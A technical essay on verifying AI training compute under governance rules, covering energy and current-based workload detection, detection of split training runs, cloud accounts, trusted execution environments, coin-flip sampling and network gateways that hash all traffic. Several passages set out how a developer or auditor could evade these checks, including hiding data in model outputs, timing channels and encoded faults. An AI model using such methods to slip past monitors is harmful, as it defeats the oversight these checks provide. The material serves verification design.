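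The third row assumes that hidden work resembles two configurations of a language-model layer that were measured on real text. This excludes pointless operations such as multiplying zeros, which use very little energy and pose no threat. The assumption may still be wrong about a cheater, because other kinds of useful computation may use less energy than those two configurations.

Even 0.059 is a lot of computing in a large fleet. It is a share of peak capacity, and real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the peak. If the same limit applied to all 100,000 H100s in the fictional fleet, 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP could go undetected in a quarter, more than the whole Llama run. Nobody knows whether it would apply, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s, read the energy from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter, and have no version of the formula for many chips working together. A meter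 on the building's supply would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty.

They used only the total energy, but the pattern of power over time may show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a current sensor on the supply to a GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector fitted only to idling and inference data flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference on the same chip, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

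This would suit a data centre that has promised to do no training at all. It is less helpful where the developer is allowed to train some models but must declare them, because the detector would flag those runs too. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the auditor would have to combine readings before investigating any of them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing for typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on how an investigation would escalate.

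The detector also depends on an honest reference recording. When the recording left out idling, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, which the auditor would notice. But if the developer secretly trained during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with nothing to alert the auditor. An auditor would want to supervise the recording or make it on its own machines.

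Total energy reveals little about a developer's models. Detailed traces are more sensitive, since researchers have recovered model designs from a GPU's magnetic emissions. The tighter limits require re-running the declared work, which exposes the data and weights as any other replay does. The auditor could also record a cluster's traffic to try to show that no undeclared workload ran, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026).

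### Runs split to stay under a threshold

A developer might log all its computing honestly and still avoid a threshold by presenting one large run as several small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. The parts might run one after another, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or at the same time on different companies' clouds, exchanging updates. A developer might also disguise training as some other kind of work.

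Their method relies on the companies that rent out computing. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten of them to be able to host a frontier training run. These companies already know who their customers are and record how many chips each job used, for how long, and how much data moved in and out. The method would require them to share this information with each other or with a regulator, and Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle to that is political.

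The first stage sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two of the limits is potentially training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because the aim is to find the pieces of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested limit is 10²⁴.

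For each customer, the second stage takes the jobs that could be training and adds up the compute used by those that ran in sequence, those that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If any total is over the legal threshold, the customer is due for inspection. For example, three consecutive jobs of 0.4×10²⁵ FLOP each add up to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would trigger an inspection under the EU's limit.

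Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help much against this, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. They also flag anyone computing fast enough to finish training a frontier model within three or four years, because they assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months on one, by which time it would be out of date.

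The method would raise many false alarms. It adds up sequential jobs without checking that one continued the work of another, so a customer who trained three unrelated models of 0.4×10²⁵ FLOP would look the same as one who split a single run. The speed test is even stricter, because completing 10²⁵ FLOP in three years takes only about 270 H100s at 40% utilisation, and many honest companies rent more than that. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they consider a missed run worse. They argue for the method case by case and don't test it on real cloud records, so it is unknown how many inspections it would cause.

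They identify one case in which the scheme fails, which is training whose parts exchange almost no data. Experiments they cite had already cut communication by a factor of about 500, though with models of at most a billion parameters. They expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic in a frontier run. If a developer trained the parts separately and merged them only at the end, they would be much harder to identify as one run. The scheme also doesn't cover a developer that owns its data centres unless that developer has to report on itself.

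Cloud records reveal less than a developer's own logs, because they contain no code, data or weights. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers for privacy. This protects small customers better than large ones, since anyone in the industry could probably guess who had rented 16,384 H100s for 68 days.

### Cloud bills and company accounts

Bills and accounts help mainly with the left side of the balance. A developer can't edit its suppliers' invoices the way it can edit its own logs, and it faces separate penalties for making false statements to investors.

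Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures when it filed to go public in 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

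The total is stronger evidence for an auditor than the split between serving and research. Anthropic records the expense as computing becomes available to it, whether or not it uses the chips, and available computing is what the inventory side of the balance has to measure. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool shared by all workloads, and the filing doesn't disclose how the company decides the split. The split has to come from internal records of what the chips were doing, so it can't serve as an independent check on those records. Putting a training run in the wrong category would leave the $8.95 billion total unchanged.

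Converting dollars into chip-hours is also very imprecise. The newsletter *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon's cloud business raised one of its prices for an H100-hour from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. The half-year's bill of $8.95 billion would buy 1.72 billion H100-hours at the lower price and 1.50 billion at the higher one. The difference, about 225 million H100-hours, is more than eight times what the Llama run used. The uncertainty is even larger in practice, because Anthropic uses four families of chips, doesn't disclose how much it uses of each, and buys most of its capacity under long contracts at prices that may be very different. At $5.97 an hour, the Llama run would cost about $159 million, less than 2% of the half-year's bill.

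An auditor would therefore do better to use the accounts to identify which suppliers to ask for records. The filing lists eight suppliers, and their delivery records could show how many chips of each type they provided and when, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess at prices. The auditor could check the developer's inventory against the total, and a payment to a supplier with no matching chips would point to a gap. The filing also mentions deals that it doesn't describe, so the auditor would need the full ledger of payments to know that the list was complete. That ledger would show the prices and termination terms that the developer had negotiated with each supplier, which the other suppliers would want to see.

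## Keeping secrets from an auditor who follows the rules

The records that confirm a compute figure also contain information about the model. An honest-but-curious auditor requests only what the procedure allows, but it can study what it receives without a time limit. It may then be able to use simple arithmetic to work out facts that the developer meant to keep private.

### What ordinary records reveal

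The formula for training compute also works backwards. An auditor who knows the total and the number of tokens can solve for the size of the model:

parameters = training compute ÷ (6 × tokens)

For the Llama run, this gives

3.8×10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15.6×10¹²) ≈ 406 billion

The model actually has 405 billion parameters, a figure Meta published. A developer that wanted to keep its model's size private would have revealed it without stating it. Rounding the compute total to two digits barely helps, because any total from 3.75 to 3.85×10²⁵ FLOP still implies between 401 and 411 billion parameters.

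If an auditor has only the chip-hours and the token count, and utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the model could have between 203 and 609 billion parameters. With the utilisation record as well, the auditor can narrow that range to almost a single value.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation gives only the number of parameters that are active for each token, but the auditor can work out the total from the size of a checkpoint file. It can read that size from a storage log without opening the checkpoint. At 12 bytes per parameter, including Adam's running averages, a 4.8-terabyte checkpoint holds about 400 billion parameters. If the compute figure implies 40 billion active parameters, the auditor learns that the model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, which is a basic design choice.

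Other records reveal more about a developer's methods. The loss curve shows how much a developer gets out of its compute, and an auditor who has seen curves from two developers can roughly tell whose methods are more efficient, though the loss also depends on the data. The scheduler log shows which small experiments came before the big run and which of them the developer scaled up.

The auditor needs most of this information to do its job. It needs the chip-hours, tokens and parameters to compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate, so an auditor who makes that comparison by hand will always learn the model's size.

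### How small disclosures add up

Suppose a compute regulator sees a training run's total compute but not its token count, and a copyright auditor sees the token count but not the total compute. Neither can work out the model's size alone. If they share these figures, or if the same firm does both audits, they can work it out with a single division.

Ranges combine in a similar way. One report might place the run between 3 and 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and another, using different bands, between 2 and 4×10²⁵. Anyone who reads both knows the total is between 3 and 4×10²⁵. A reader who has the token count can then calculate that the model has 321 to 427 billion parameters, compared with 321 to 534 billion from the first report alone.

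A developer could hide its exact figures by adding a random error to each one, but it would have to draw the error once and reuse it in every report. Otherwise, a reader could average the reports to remove most of the error. If each report is typically off by 10%, the average of 25 reports on the same run is off by about 2%. Cumulative totals can also reveal roughly how many hours went into a single model, because a reader can subtract each total from the next. If a company's reported training hours rise by 26.6 million in a quarter and it releases one large model soon afterwards, that model probably accounts for most of the increase.

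The developer should keep one list of everything it has told any auditor about each model, and check each new request against the whole list. It should also use the same bands in every report. The list still can't include what an auditor has learned from former employees or the press.

### Contracts, escorts and limited reports

A non-disclosure agreement forbids the auditor to pass on what it learns. It works only if a breach would come to light, the developer could show where the information came from, and a court could impose a serious penalty. These conditions probably hold for an audit firm in the developer's own country, but no court could enforce the agreement against a rival state. The agreement also does little to stop people from using what they learned without repeating it. For example, an analyst who has seen which experiments failed can steer the next client away from them without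 saying why.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of that problem by excluding people who would profit from the knowledge, such as an analyst who owns shares in a competitor, but they rely on analysts to declare their interests truthfully. A cooling-off period bars analysts from joining a competitor for a set time after the audit, such as a year. This relies on the secrets being out of date by then, which is plausible for a schedule of planned runs but less so for a good method of preparing data. Long bans probably also shrink the pool of auditors, since the people best able to read a frontier training log tend to be those who might work for a developer.

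On-site reading lets the auditor see records without copying them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes having the auditor's representative read the data in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember. This supervision has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where escorts have accompanied inspectors for decades, as Baker and colleagues point out.

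The method assumes that the secrets are too big to memorise. Nobody can memorise 405 billion weights, but an auditor can remember a parameter count, a learning rate or the idea behind a new training technique. An AI agent might eventually replace the human reader and report only its conclusion. The developer could then delete the agent and its memory of what it read.

Need-to-know access divides the records among several people. One analyst checks the chip-hours against the scheduler log, another checks the token count against the data manifest, and neither sees the other's figure. But somebody has to compare the results, and that person can calculate the model's size. The division also fails if the analysts talk to each other, and a cautious developer would assume that they do, because they work for the same organisation.

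The auditor can also agree to publish only a verdict or a range. If it reports that a run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a reader who knows the token count can conclude only that the model has more than 107 billion parameters. If it reports a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the same reader can conclude that the model has between 107 billion and 1.07 trillion parameters. This protects the developer from the report's readers, but the auditor's own files still contain everything it needed to reach the verdict.

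### Replay on a cluster that both sides trust

Hiding the figures even from the auditor requires a machine that checks them and reveals only the result. Such a machine matters most for replay, which needs the weights, data and code.

One option is to replay the training on a small cluster that neither side controls alone. Baker and colleagues divide the work according to what each side fears. The auditor supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows the replay is genuine. The developer controls what leaves the building by restricting the cluster's connections, watching the operators' screens and searching people for storage devices on their way out. It may need to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

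A few hundred chips can replay a sample of the run, and the cluster's output can be tiny. One pass or fail for each of 299 segments is 299 bits, or 38 bytes, while a 16-bit copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes. The developer can also predict much of what the output should contain and hold back anything unexpected.

Nobody has yet built such a cluster to a standard that rival states would accept. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to six years, partly because both sides would find it hard to trust existing chips. They suggest that states with enough political will could use simpler methods sooner, such as on-site staff who have little outside contact.

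In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues combine a neutral data centre with commitments. The developer's own data centre commits to its data and code as it works. The neutral data centre later checks that the files it receives match those commitments, runs the tests and releases the results. Both sides would have to inspect the hardware at both sites and monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

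### One query through a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. It could provide much of the protection of a guarded building at lower cost. Before anyone sends it secrets, they need evidence of what software it is running. In remote attestation, the chip provides this evidence by signing a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that the chip maker vouches for. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on how well the maker built the environment, how current the list of approved software is, and how much people trust the maker's system for vouching for keys.

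Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for safety tests, in which the developer hides its model and the auditor hides its questions. Similar steps could answer a compute query, such as whether a run took more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on an audit program, and both read its code. The program checks the developer's logs against the committed Merkle root, adds up the compute and outputs only yes or no.
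2. The trusted environment loads the program and creates a public key for encrypting files and a private key for decrypting them. The chip signs a report that contains the public key and hashes of the software it has loaded.
3. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's public key and compare the hashes with those of the agreed program.
4. The developer encrypts its logs so that only the environment can read them, and uploads them. The auditor uploads its own inputs in the same way, such as a list of records to sample.
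5. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops faulty or hostile code from interfering with the rest of the environment.
6. The program gives its answer. The chip signs that answer together with hashes of the program and the logs, and the parties publish the signed result in a public register.

The auditor learns whether the run was over the threshold but never sees the total. The program could also compare the hardware and architecture estimates without showing them to anyone.

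Schnabl and colleagues let the auditor hide its code from the developer, which makes sense if the code contains test questions that the developer could prepare for. A compute audit doesn't need hidden code, and the developer should insist on reading the program, because a hidden program could include secrets in its output.

Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the chip maker. The developer has to trust that the environment won't leak its logs and that nobody can use the maker's keys to pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one. The auditor, and any regulator or member of the public who later reads the register, has to trust that a signed answer came from the agreed program. Such trust may be acceptable for a European regulator and an American developer that both use the same American chips, but it is much harder to imagine between the United States and China.

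Running the audit on chips from several makers protects the auditor better against false answers but makes the developer's logs more likely to leak. Suppose there are three makers, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. If all three answers have to agree, a false one gets through only if all three chips have flaws, a one in 8,000 chance. But the environment on each chip holds a copy of the logs, and a single flaw is enough to expose them, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% with one maker to 14% with three.

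The signature shows that the program ran on certain logs, not that the logs were true. Attestation of the training itself would help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a near-term version in which trusted environments sign records of the work as it happens and auditors read them by hand. This makes forgery harder but shows the auditor everything. Later versions could check the records automatically and keep the model's details private.

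Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on ordinary processors (CPUs) in Amazon's cloud, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The same test on an unprotected CPU cost $2.61, so protection slightly more than doubled the cost. These costs hardly matter for a query that only adds up logs, but they would make replaying a large model's training on CPUs too expensive, so the auditor needs protected GPUs for that.

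### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Three of them bear directly on keeping secrets from an auditor:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research |
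| Remote attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires research and development |
| Trusted environments that attest AI workloads for a regulator | Requires research and development |

The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, not a survey of experts. One reason for them is out of date. The taxonomy says trusted environments on GPUs are limited to a single chip, but Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight protected Nvidia B200s at once.

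With 16-bit arithmetic, protection lengthened each training step by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model and 13% for a conventional one. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips. With 8-bit arithmetic, the conventional model's steps took 24% longer. If an overhead of 10% to 13% applied to the Llama run, it would add 2.7 to 3.5 million chip-hours, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

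The overhead measured by Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, may not apply to the Llama run, which used 16,384 chips, because they tested only eight in one machine. Nvidia's protected mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network, so data going to another machine has to pass through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead.

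Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack extends this protection to 72 GPUs and the links between them, treating them as one unit. The platform has entered production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and several cloud companies are adopting Nvidia's protected mode. One rack should be enough to replay training segments for a model the size of Llama 3.1, whose weights and training state would fill about 61 H100s. Protecting a whole run on as many GPUs as Meta used would require 228 racks and secure connections between them.

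Protecting data can also make auditing harder. Nvidia's protected mode turns off the tools that trace individual operations on the GPU, because a snooper could use them to learn about the data. An auditor who wanted an independent utilisation figure would therefore need another source.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for older GPUs. A protected CPU holds the model and the checking program, an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the CPU recomputes a random part of them. The GPU handles the training data without protection, so an auditor who owned the GPU could read the data. This isn't a problem if the developer owns the GPU.

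### Reservations about trusting the chip

Trusted environments are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, their designers did not intend them to withstand a physical attacker, so an auditor has to assess the site separately from the attestation. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported an attack on Intel's and AMD's protections by someone who controls the server and its memory hardware.

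An honest-but-curious auditor could host the server without endangering the developer's secrets, because it wouldn't open the server up. The developer has more reason to tamper, since a forged attestation could hide a false total. So if the developer hosts the server, the auditor needs seals, cameras or inspections to detect tampering.

The taxonomy divides attackers into commercial companies, well-funded groups and states. According to the taxonomy, existing security features can, in principle, deal with the methods a company is likely to use, such as altering a chip's firmware. A state could edit the circuits of individual chips in a laboratory, but could hardly do this to thousands of them. Because no chip can resist every attack, the taxonomy recommends guarding against states with hardware that shows signs of tampering, backed by inspections.

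The connection to the machine can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which an attacker silently redirected attestation-based connections to a compromised computer. In the compute query, a developer could verify that an environment is genuine and then unknowingly send its logs to somebody else.

Baker and colleagues are doubtful about the security of the AI chips themselves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for trusted environments and secure start-up. Software updates can fix some flaws, but fixing a mistake in the circuits usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate checking devices, which engineers could design for security alone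 and replace without changing the AI chips.

### If the auditor stops following the rules

If the auditor becomes malicious, measures that rely on its restraint fail, but measures that the developer or the hardware enforces can still work, at least partly.

| Measure | Who or what enforces it | Effect on a malicious auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Courts | Fails unless someone discovers the breach |
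| Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules | The auditor and courts | Fail if staff hide their interests |
| Need-to-know access | The auditor's managers | Fails once analysts share what they know |
| Verdict or range only | The auditor | Fails, because the auditor has the full figures |
| On-site reading | The developer's escorts | Still protects large files, but not facts that people can memorise |
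| Jointly trusted cluster | The developer's control of the exits | Still protects large files; small facts could leak through the results |
| Trusted environment with a fixed program | The chip | Still protects the records if the auditor can't tamper with the machine |

A malicious auditor that operates the jointly trusted cluster could try to hide a message in its verdicts. The model's parameter count fits into 39 bits, so 299 verdicts could easily encode it. But a developer with honest records expects nearly every segment to pass. To send the number, the auditor would have to report a string of false failures, and the developer would notice and demand a second replay.

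If the auditor changes the program in a trusted environment, the program's hash changes too, and the developer can refuse to upload anything. An auditor that has the machine to itself could attack the hardware instead, so the developer shouldn't let it host the machine unsupervised. The developer's secrets are also at risk if the auditor is a government that can pressure the chip maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that avoids this risk because it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

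An auditor can still learn secrets from a fixed program by choosing its inputs, for example by trying a series of thresholds to narrow down the exact compute total. The developer can prevent this by writing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold into the program before both sides approve it.

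## Limiting an auditor who may break the rules

If the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is written into the audit program, the auditor cannot choose it, but a malicious auditor can still exploit the other decisions it makes. The developer needs a procedure and equipment that limit what the auditor can learn even when it cheats.

### What a malicious auditor could do

A malicious auditor could request the records that reveal the most instead of those that best test the compute figure. For example, it could take all its samples from the end of training, or from experiments that a competitor wants to know about.

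The auditor could also request too many samples. Replaying 299 random steps of a million-step run shows the auditor about 0.03% of the training data, if the developer used each document once. An auditor that drew a new sample every day for a year would see about 10%, though each day's request would look reasonable.

An audit may also require the auditor's own devices inside the data centre. Cankaya, whose treaty proposal relies on tapping the data centre's network, describes three ways such a device could leak secrets. It could send them covertly over the cable that carries its legitimate reports, it could send them through a side channel that gets past the building's defences, or a corrupt inspector or guard could help get them out.

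A malicious auditor could pass what it learns to a rival. No procedure can undo a leak, so the aim is to keep secrets from reaching the auditor at all. The auditor could also lie about its verdict, and the remedy for that is evidence that outsiders can check.

### When to assume the worst

A malicious auditor is a realistic assumption between rival states. In Cankaya's worst case, the auditor is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal weights, code and training data. The developer is a similar alliance that wants to break the agreement in secret. Both have the best hackers in the world, and no court could punish either for a leak.

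Assuming a malicious auditor can also be realistic when a private firm audits competitors. Such a firm is normally a covert party at worst, because it would lose clients if it were caught. But if one competitor provides most of its income, that competitor could compensate the firm for the lost clients, and the threat of exposure would no longer deter it.

Assuming that the auditor may break the rules is probably excessive for a national regulator that only wants chip-hours and a token count and whose staff face prosecution for leaks, unless an intruder could easily take over the regulator's computers.

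### Drawing the sample by coin flip

The developer can stop an auditor from targeting its questions by insisting that they pick the sample together. Once the developer has committed to its records, the two sides flip a coin by exchanging messages:

1. The auditor picks a random string a, joins it to a second random string r, and sends the developer the hash H(a ‖ r).
2. The developer replies with a random string b of its own.
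3. The auditor reveals a and r, and the developer checks them against the hash.
4. Both sides compute a ⊕ b, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result picks the sample.

Suppose they want one of 16 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 15. The auditor commits to 1011 and the developer replies with 0110:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

In binary, 1101 is 13, so the auditor opens checkpoint 13.

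For any fixed b, each of the 16 possible values of a gives a different result. So if the auditor picks a at random, each checkpoint has a 1 in 16 chance of being drawn, whatever b the developer sends. The same holds for the auditor's a if the developer picks b at random, so the draw is fair as long as one party is honest.

This works only if neither string depends on the other. The commitment ensures this by hiding *a* until the developer has sent *b* and preventing the auditor from changing *a* afterwards.

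A real audit would use longer strings, perhaps 256 bits. To pick 299 steps, both sides could hash the result together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and read a step number from each hash.

The weak point is step 3, when the developer has replied and only the auditor knows the sample. If the auditor dislikes the sample, it can refuse to open its commitment, blame a crash and ask for another draw. In the earlier example of 100 samples from a million steps, about 2% of honest draws include four or more of the secret last 10,000 steps. An auditor that could restart freely could keep drawing until it got such a sample, which would take about 50 attempts on average.

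Swapping the roles would give the developer the same advantage. If 1% of its records are false, a random sample of 299 misses all of them about 5% of the time. A developer that could refuse up to ten draws would escape detection 43% of the time.

The auditor should therefore commit first, and any draw it fails to open should still count toward its limit on draws. A developer that refuses to reply in step 2 gains only a delay, because it doesn't yet know the sample. A developer that withholds the records after step 3 has failed the audit. If the auditor saves a and r before it starts, it can still open the commitment a day late after a real crash.

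### Challenge budgets and fixed questions

A fair coin flip determines which records the auditor checks, but it doesn't limit how many it checks or what it learns from them. The parties need to agree on a challenge budget, the number of records the auditor may test in a given period. The sampling formula gives a sensible starting point of 299 challenges for a 95% chance of detecting a run in which 1% of the records are false, or about 3,200 if 0.1% are false. Unopened draws and repeat audits of the same run should count towards the budget.

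A fixed question format prevents the auditor from inventing its own questions. In Cankaya's design, a challenge is a list of hashes the auditor already holds. The developer brings the matching data to an isolated room inside its own facility, where each side has a computer it trusts. Both computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree. If the computers find no problem, the answer contains only the hashes the auditor asked about. If they do find one, the answer can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

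Even this leaves the auditor a way to send messages. Its computer has had access to the developer's secrets and can deliberately report a wrong result to block an answer. Cankaya counts each such event as a one-bit leak, and proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

The budget has to be very small if the auditor's computer can choose which checks go wrong. There are about 9.4×10¹¹ ways to place six faults among 299 checks, which is enough to encode a 39-bit number. Six well-placed faults could reveal the exact parameter count of a model the size of Llama 3.1. The parties can prevent this by releasing one verdict for the whole batch, which carries only one bit, but then the auditor doesn't know which record failed until the two sides investigate.

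### Equipment that both sides can inspect

The developer would like to check that the auditor's devices contain nothing harmful, but nobody knows how to do this reliably for a modern chip. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which made the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

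Cankaya therefore limits joint inspection to parts that don't process information. The most important is the passive optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either side can remove a splitter at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory. Each side supplies its own processors and uses splitters to watch what the other side's processors send.

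Challenges enter the isolated room through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The developer also watches the link through splitters, so it would notice any light travelling the wrong way.

The auditor's device could send a correct answer while hiding a message in the timing of the bits or the colour of the light. To remove any hidden message, the developer's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the developer chooses. This also gives the developer a chance to alter the answer, so a second splitter returns a copy to the auditor's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

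Inspectors themselves are hard to check. Cankaya suggests that the developer insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

### A gateway that hashes all traffic

Cankaya and colleagues describe how these parts could monitor a whole data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes in either direction. The auditor keeps the hashes and can later check a random sample. If the developer can show that declared work produced all the traffic, it could not have got the results of undeclared work out of the building.

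The gateway has to stop both sides from hiding messages in the traffic. A packet, the unit in which networks send data, goes through several stages:

1. Before the packet arrives, each side's number generator commits to a list of random values. Both then reveal their lists and combine them by coin flip.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, using the shared random values. It sets any padding to zero and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.
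3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
4. A processor that the auditor trusts hashes the contents of a group of packets.
5. The hash goes through a re-timer controlled by the developer, then over a dedicated fibre to the auditor.

Even header fields that seem trivial need this treatment. A data centre that opens a connection can choose from about 28,000 port numbers, so each connection could carry almost 15 hidden bits. A fixed rule for these fields would also remove the hidden bits, but predictable values would help outsiders hijack connections.

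In this coin flip, both sides commit before either reveals anything, which allows an attack that the simpler version doesn't. One side could copy the other's commitment, wait for the other side to open it, and then open the copy with the same values. The two lists would be identical, so every combined bit would be 0. To prevent this, each side can include its name in what it hashes.

The auditor's hash processor may read customers' messages unencrypted, which is safe only because the processor has no private way to send them anywhere. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, and the developer recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic. Each input has only one correct hash, so the processor can't hide a message in a hash without causing a mismatch that the developer would see. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by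 the other.

A splitter alone reveals a leak but doesn't prevent it, which may not be enough against an auditor that doesn't mind being caught. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the fibre carries about 6 gigabytes of hashes a second, so a tap that started sending customers' messages instead could leak a great deal before anyone reacted. The developer would do better to hold each batch in the re-timer until it has checked the hashes.

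The auditor may also try to guess what a hash stands for. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and if the gateway hashed each token separately, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a random string before hashing, but the developer could use that string to hide data. Timestamps and other unpredictable details in each message already make guessing harder, but Cankaya and colleagues don't want to depend on them.

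They calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2×10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to try every sequence of fewer than seven tokens, so they suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time. Ten could be too few for predictable text. If only ten tokens are plausible at each position, the same chip could try all 10¹⁰ possible sequences in 50 microseconds. Their other suggestion, hashing 100 packets together, is much safer.

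#### What it would cost

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Storage would cost more, because the developer has to keep the original data in case the auditor asks about it. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends every token in a separate packet, they estimate 1,260 petabytes a year for the developer and 200 petabytes of hashes for the auditor. The developer's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending and hashing tokens in larger groups could cut the storage by several orders of magnitude.

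Nobody has built the full device. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports benchmarks of the hashing step on ordinary processors and on network cards with their own processors. Existing wardens can handle links of 100 gigabits a second.

#### What it leaves out

The gateway monitors only network links, and only at data centres the auditor knows about. Other people have to make sure that nothing leaves by radio, through the power lines or carried out by hand. The gateway also doesn't cover the guarded building where the parties check the records, and it doesn't check whether the declared work was allowed. The developer can still hide messages in traffic going into the data centre.

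The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from getting out, but it does not directly detect the run, and some channels remain open. The developer could fake hardware failures and encode information in the moment when each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about one kilobit a day for 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, sending the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 18 million years, though a short message could still get through.

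Hiding data in the model's answers is far more effective. The auditor can re-run a sample of the answers, but honest runs differ slightly, so it has to accept some deviation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this lets the developer hide about 0.1 bits per token. At full capacity, 200,000 GPUs produce 400 million tokens a second, which could carry 40 megabits of hidden data. At that rate, sending out the Llama weights would take about two days.

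### Putting a bound on unexplained output

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), bases its audit on measuring this leftover. As with the gateway, a device records commitments to all traffic passing through it, and neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The auditor regularly picks an output at random, and the developer has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden data in the output.

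Information theory gives a way to measure that room. If a re-run of the declared work gives probability p to the token that actually appeared, that token contains −log₂ p bits that the declared work doesn't explain. For a whole answer, the auditor adds these up:

unexplained bits = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

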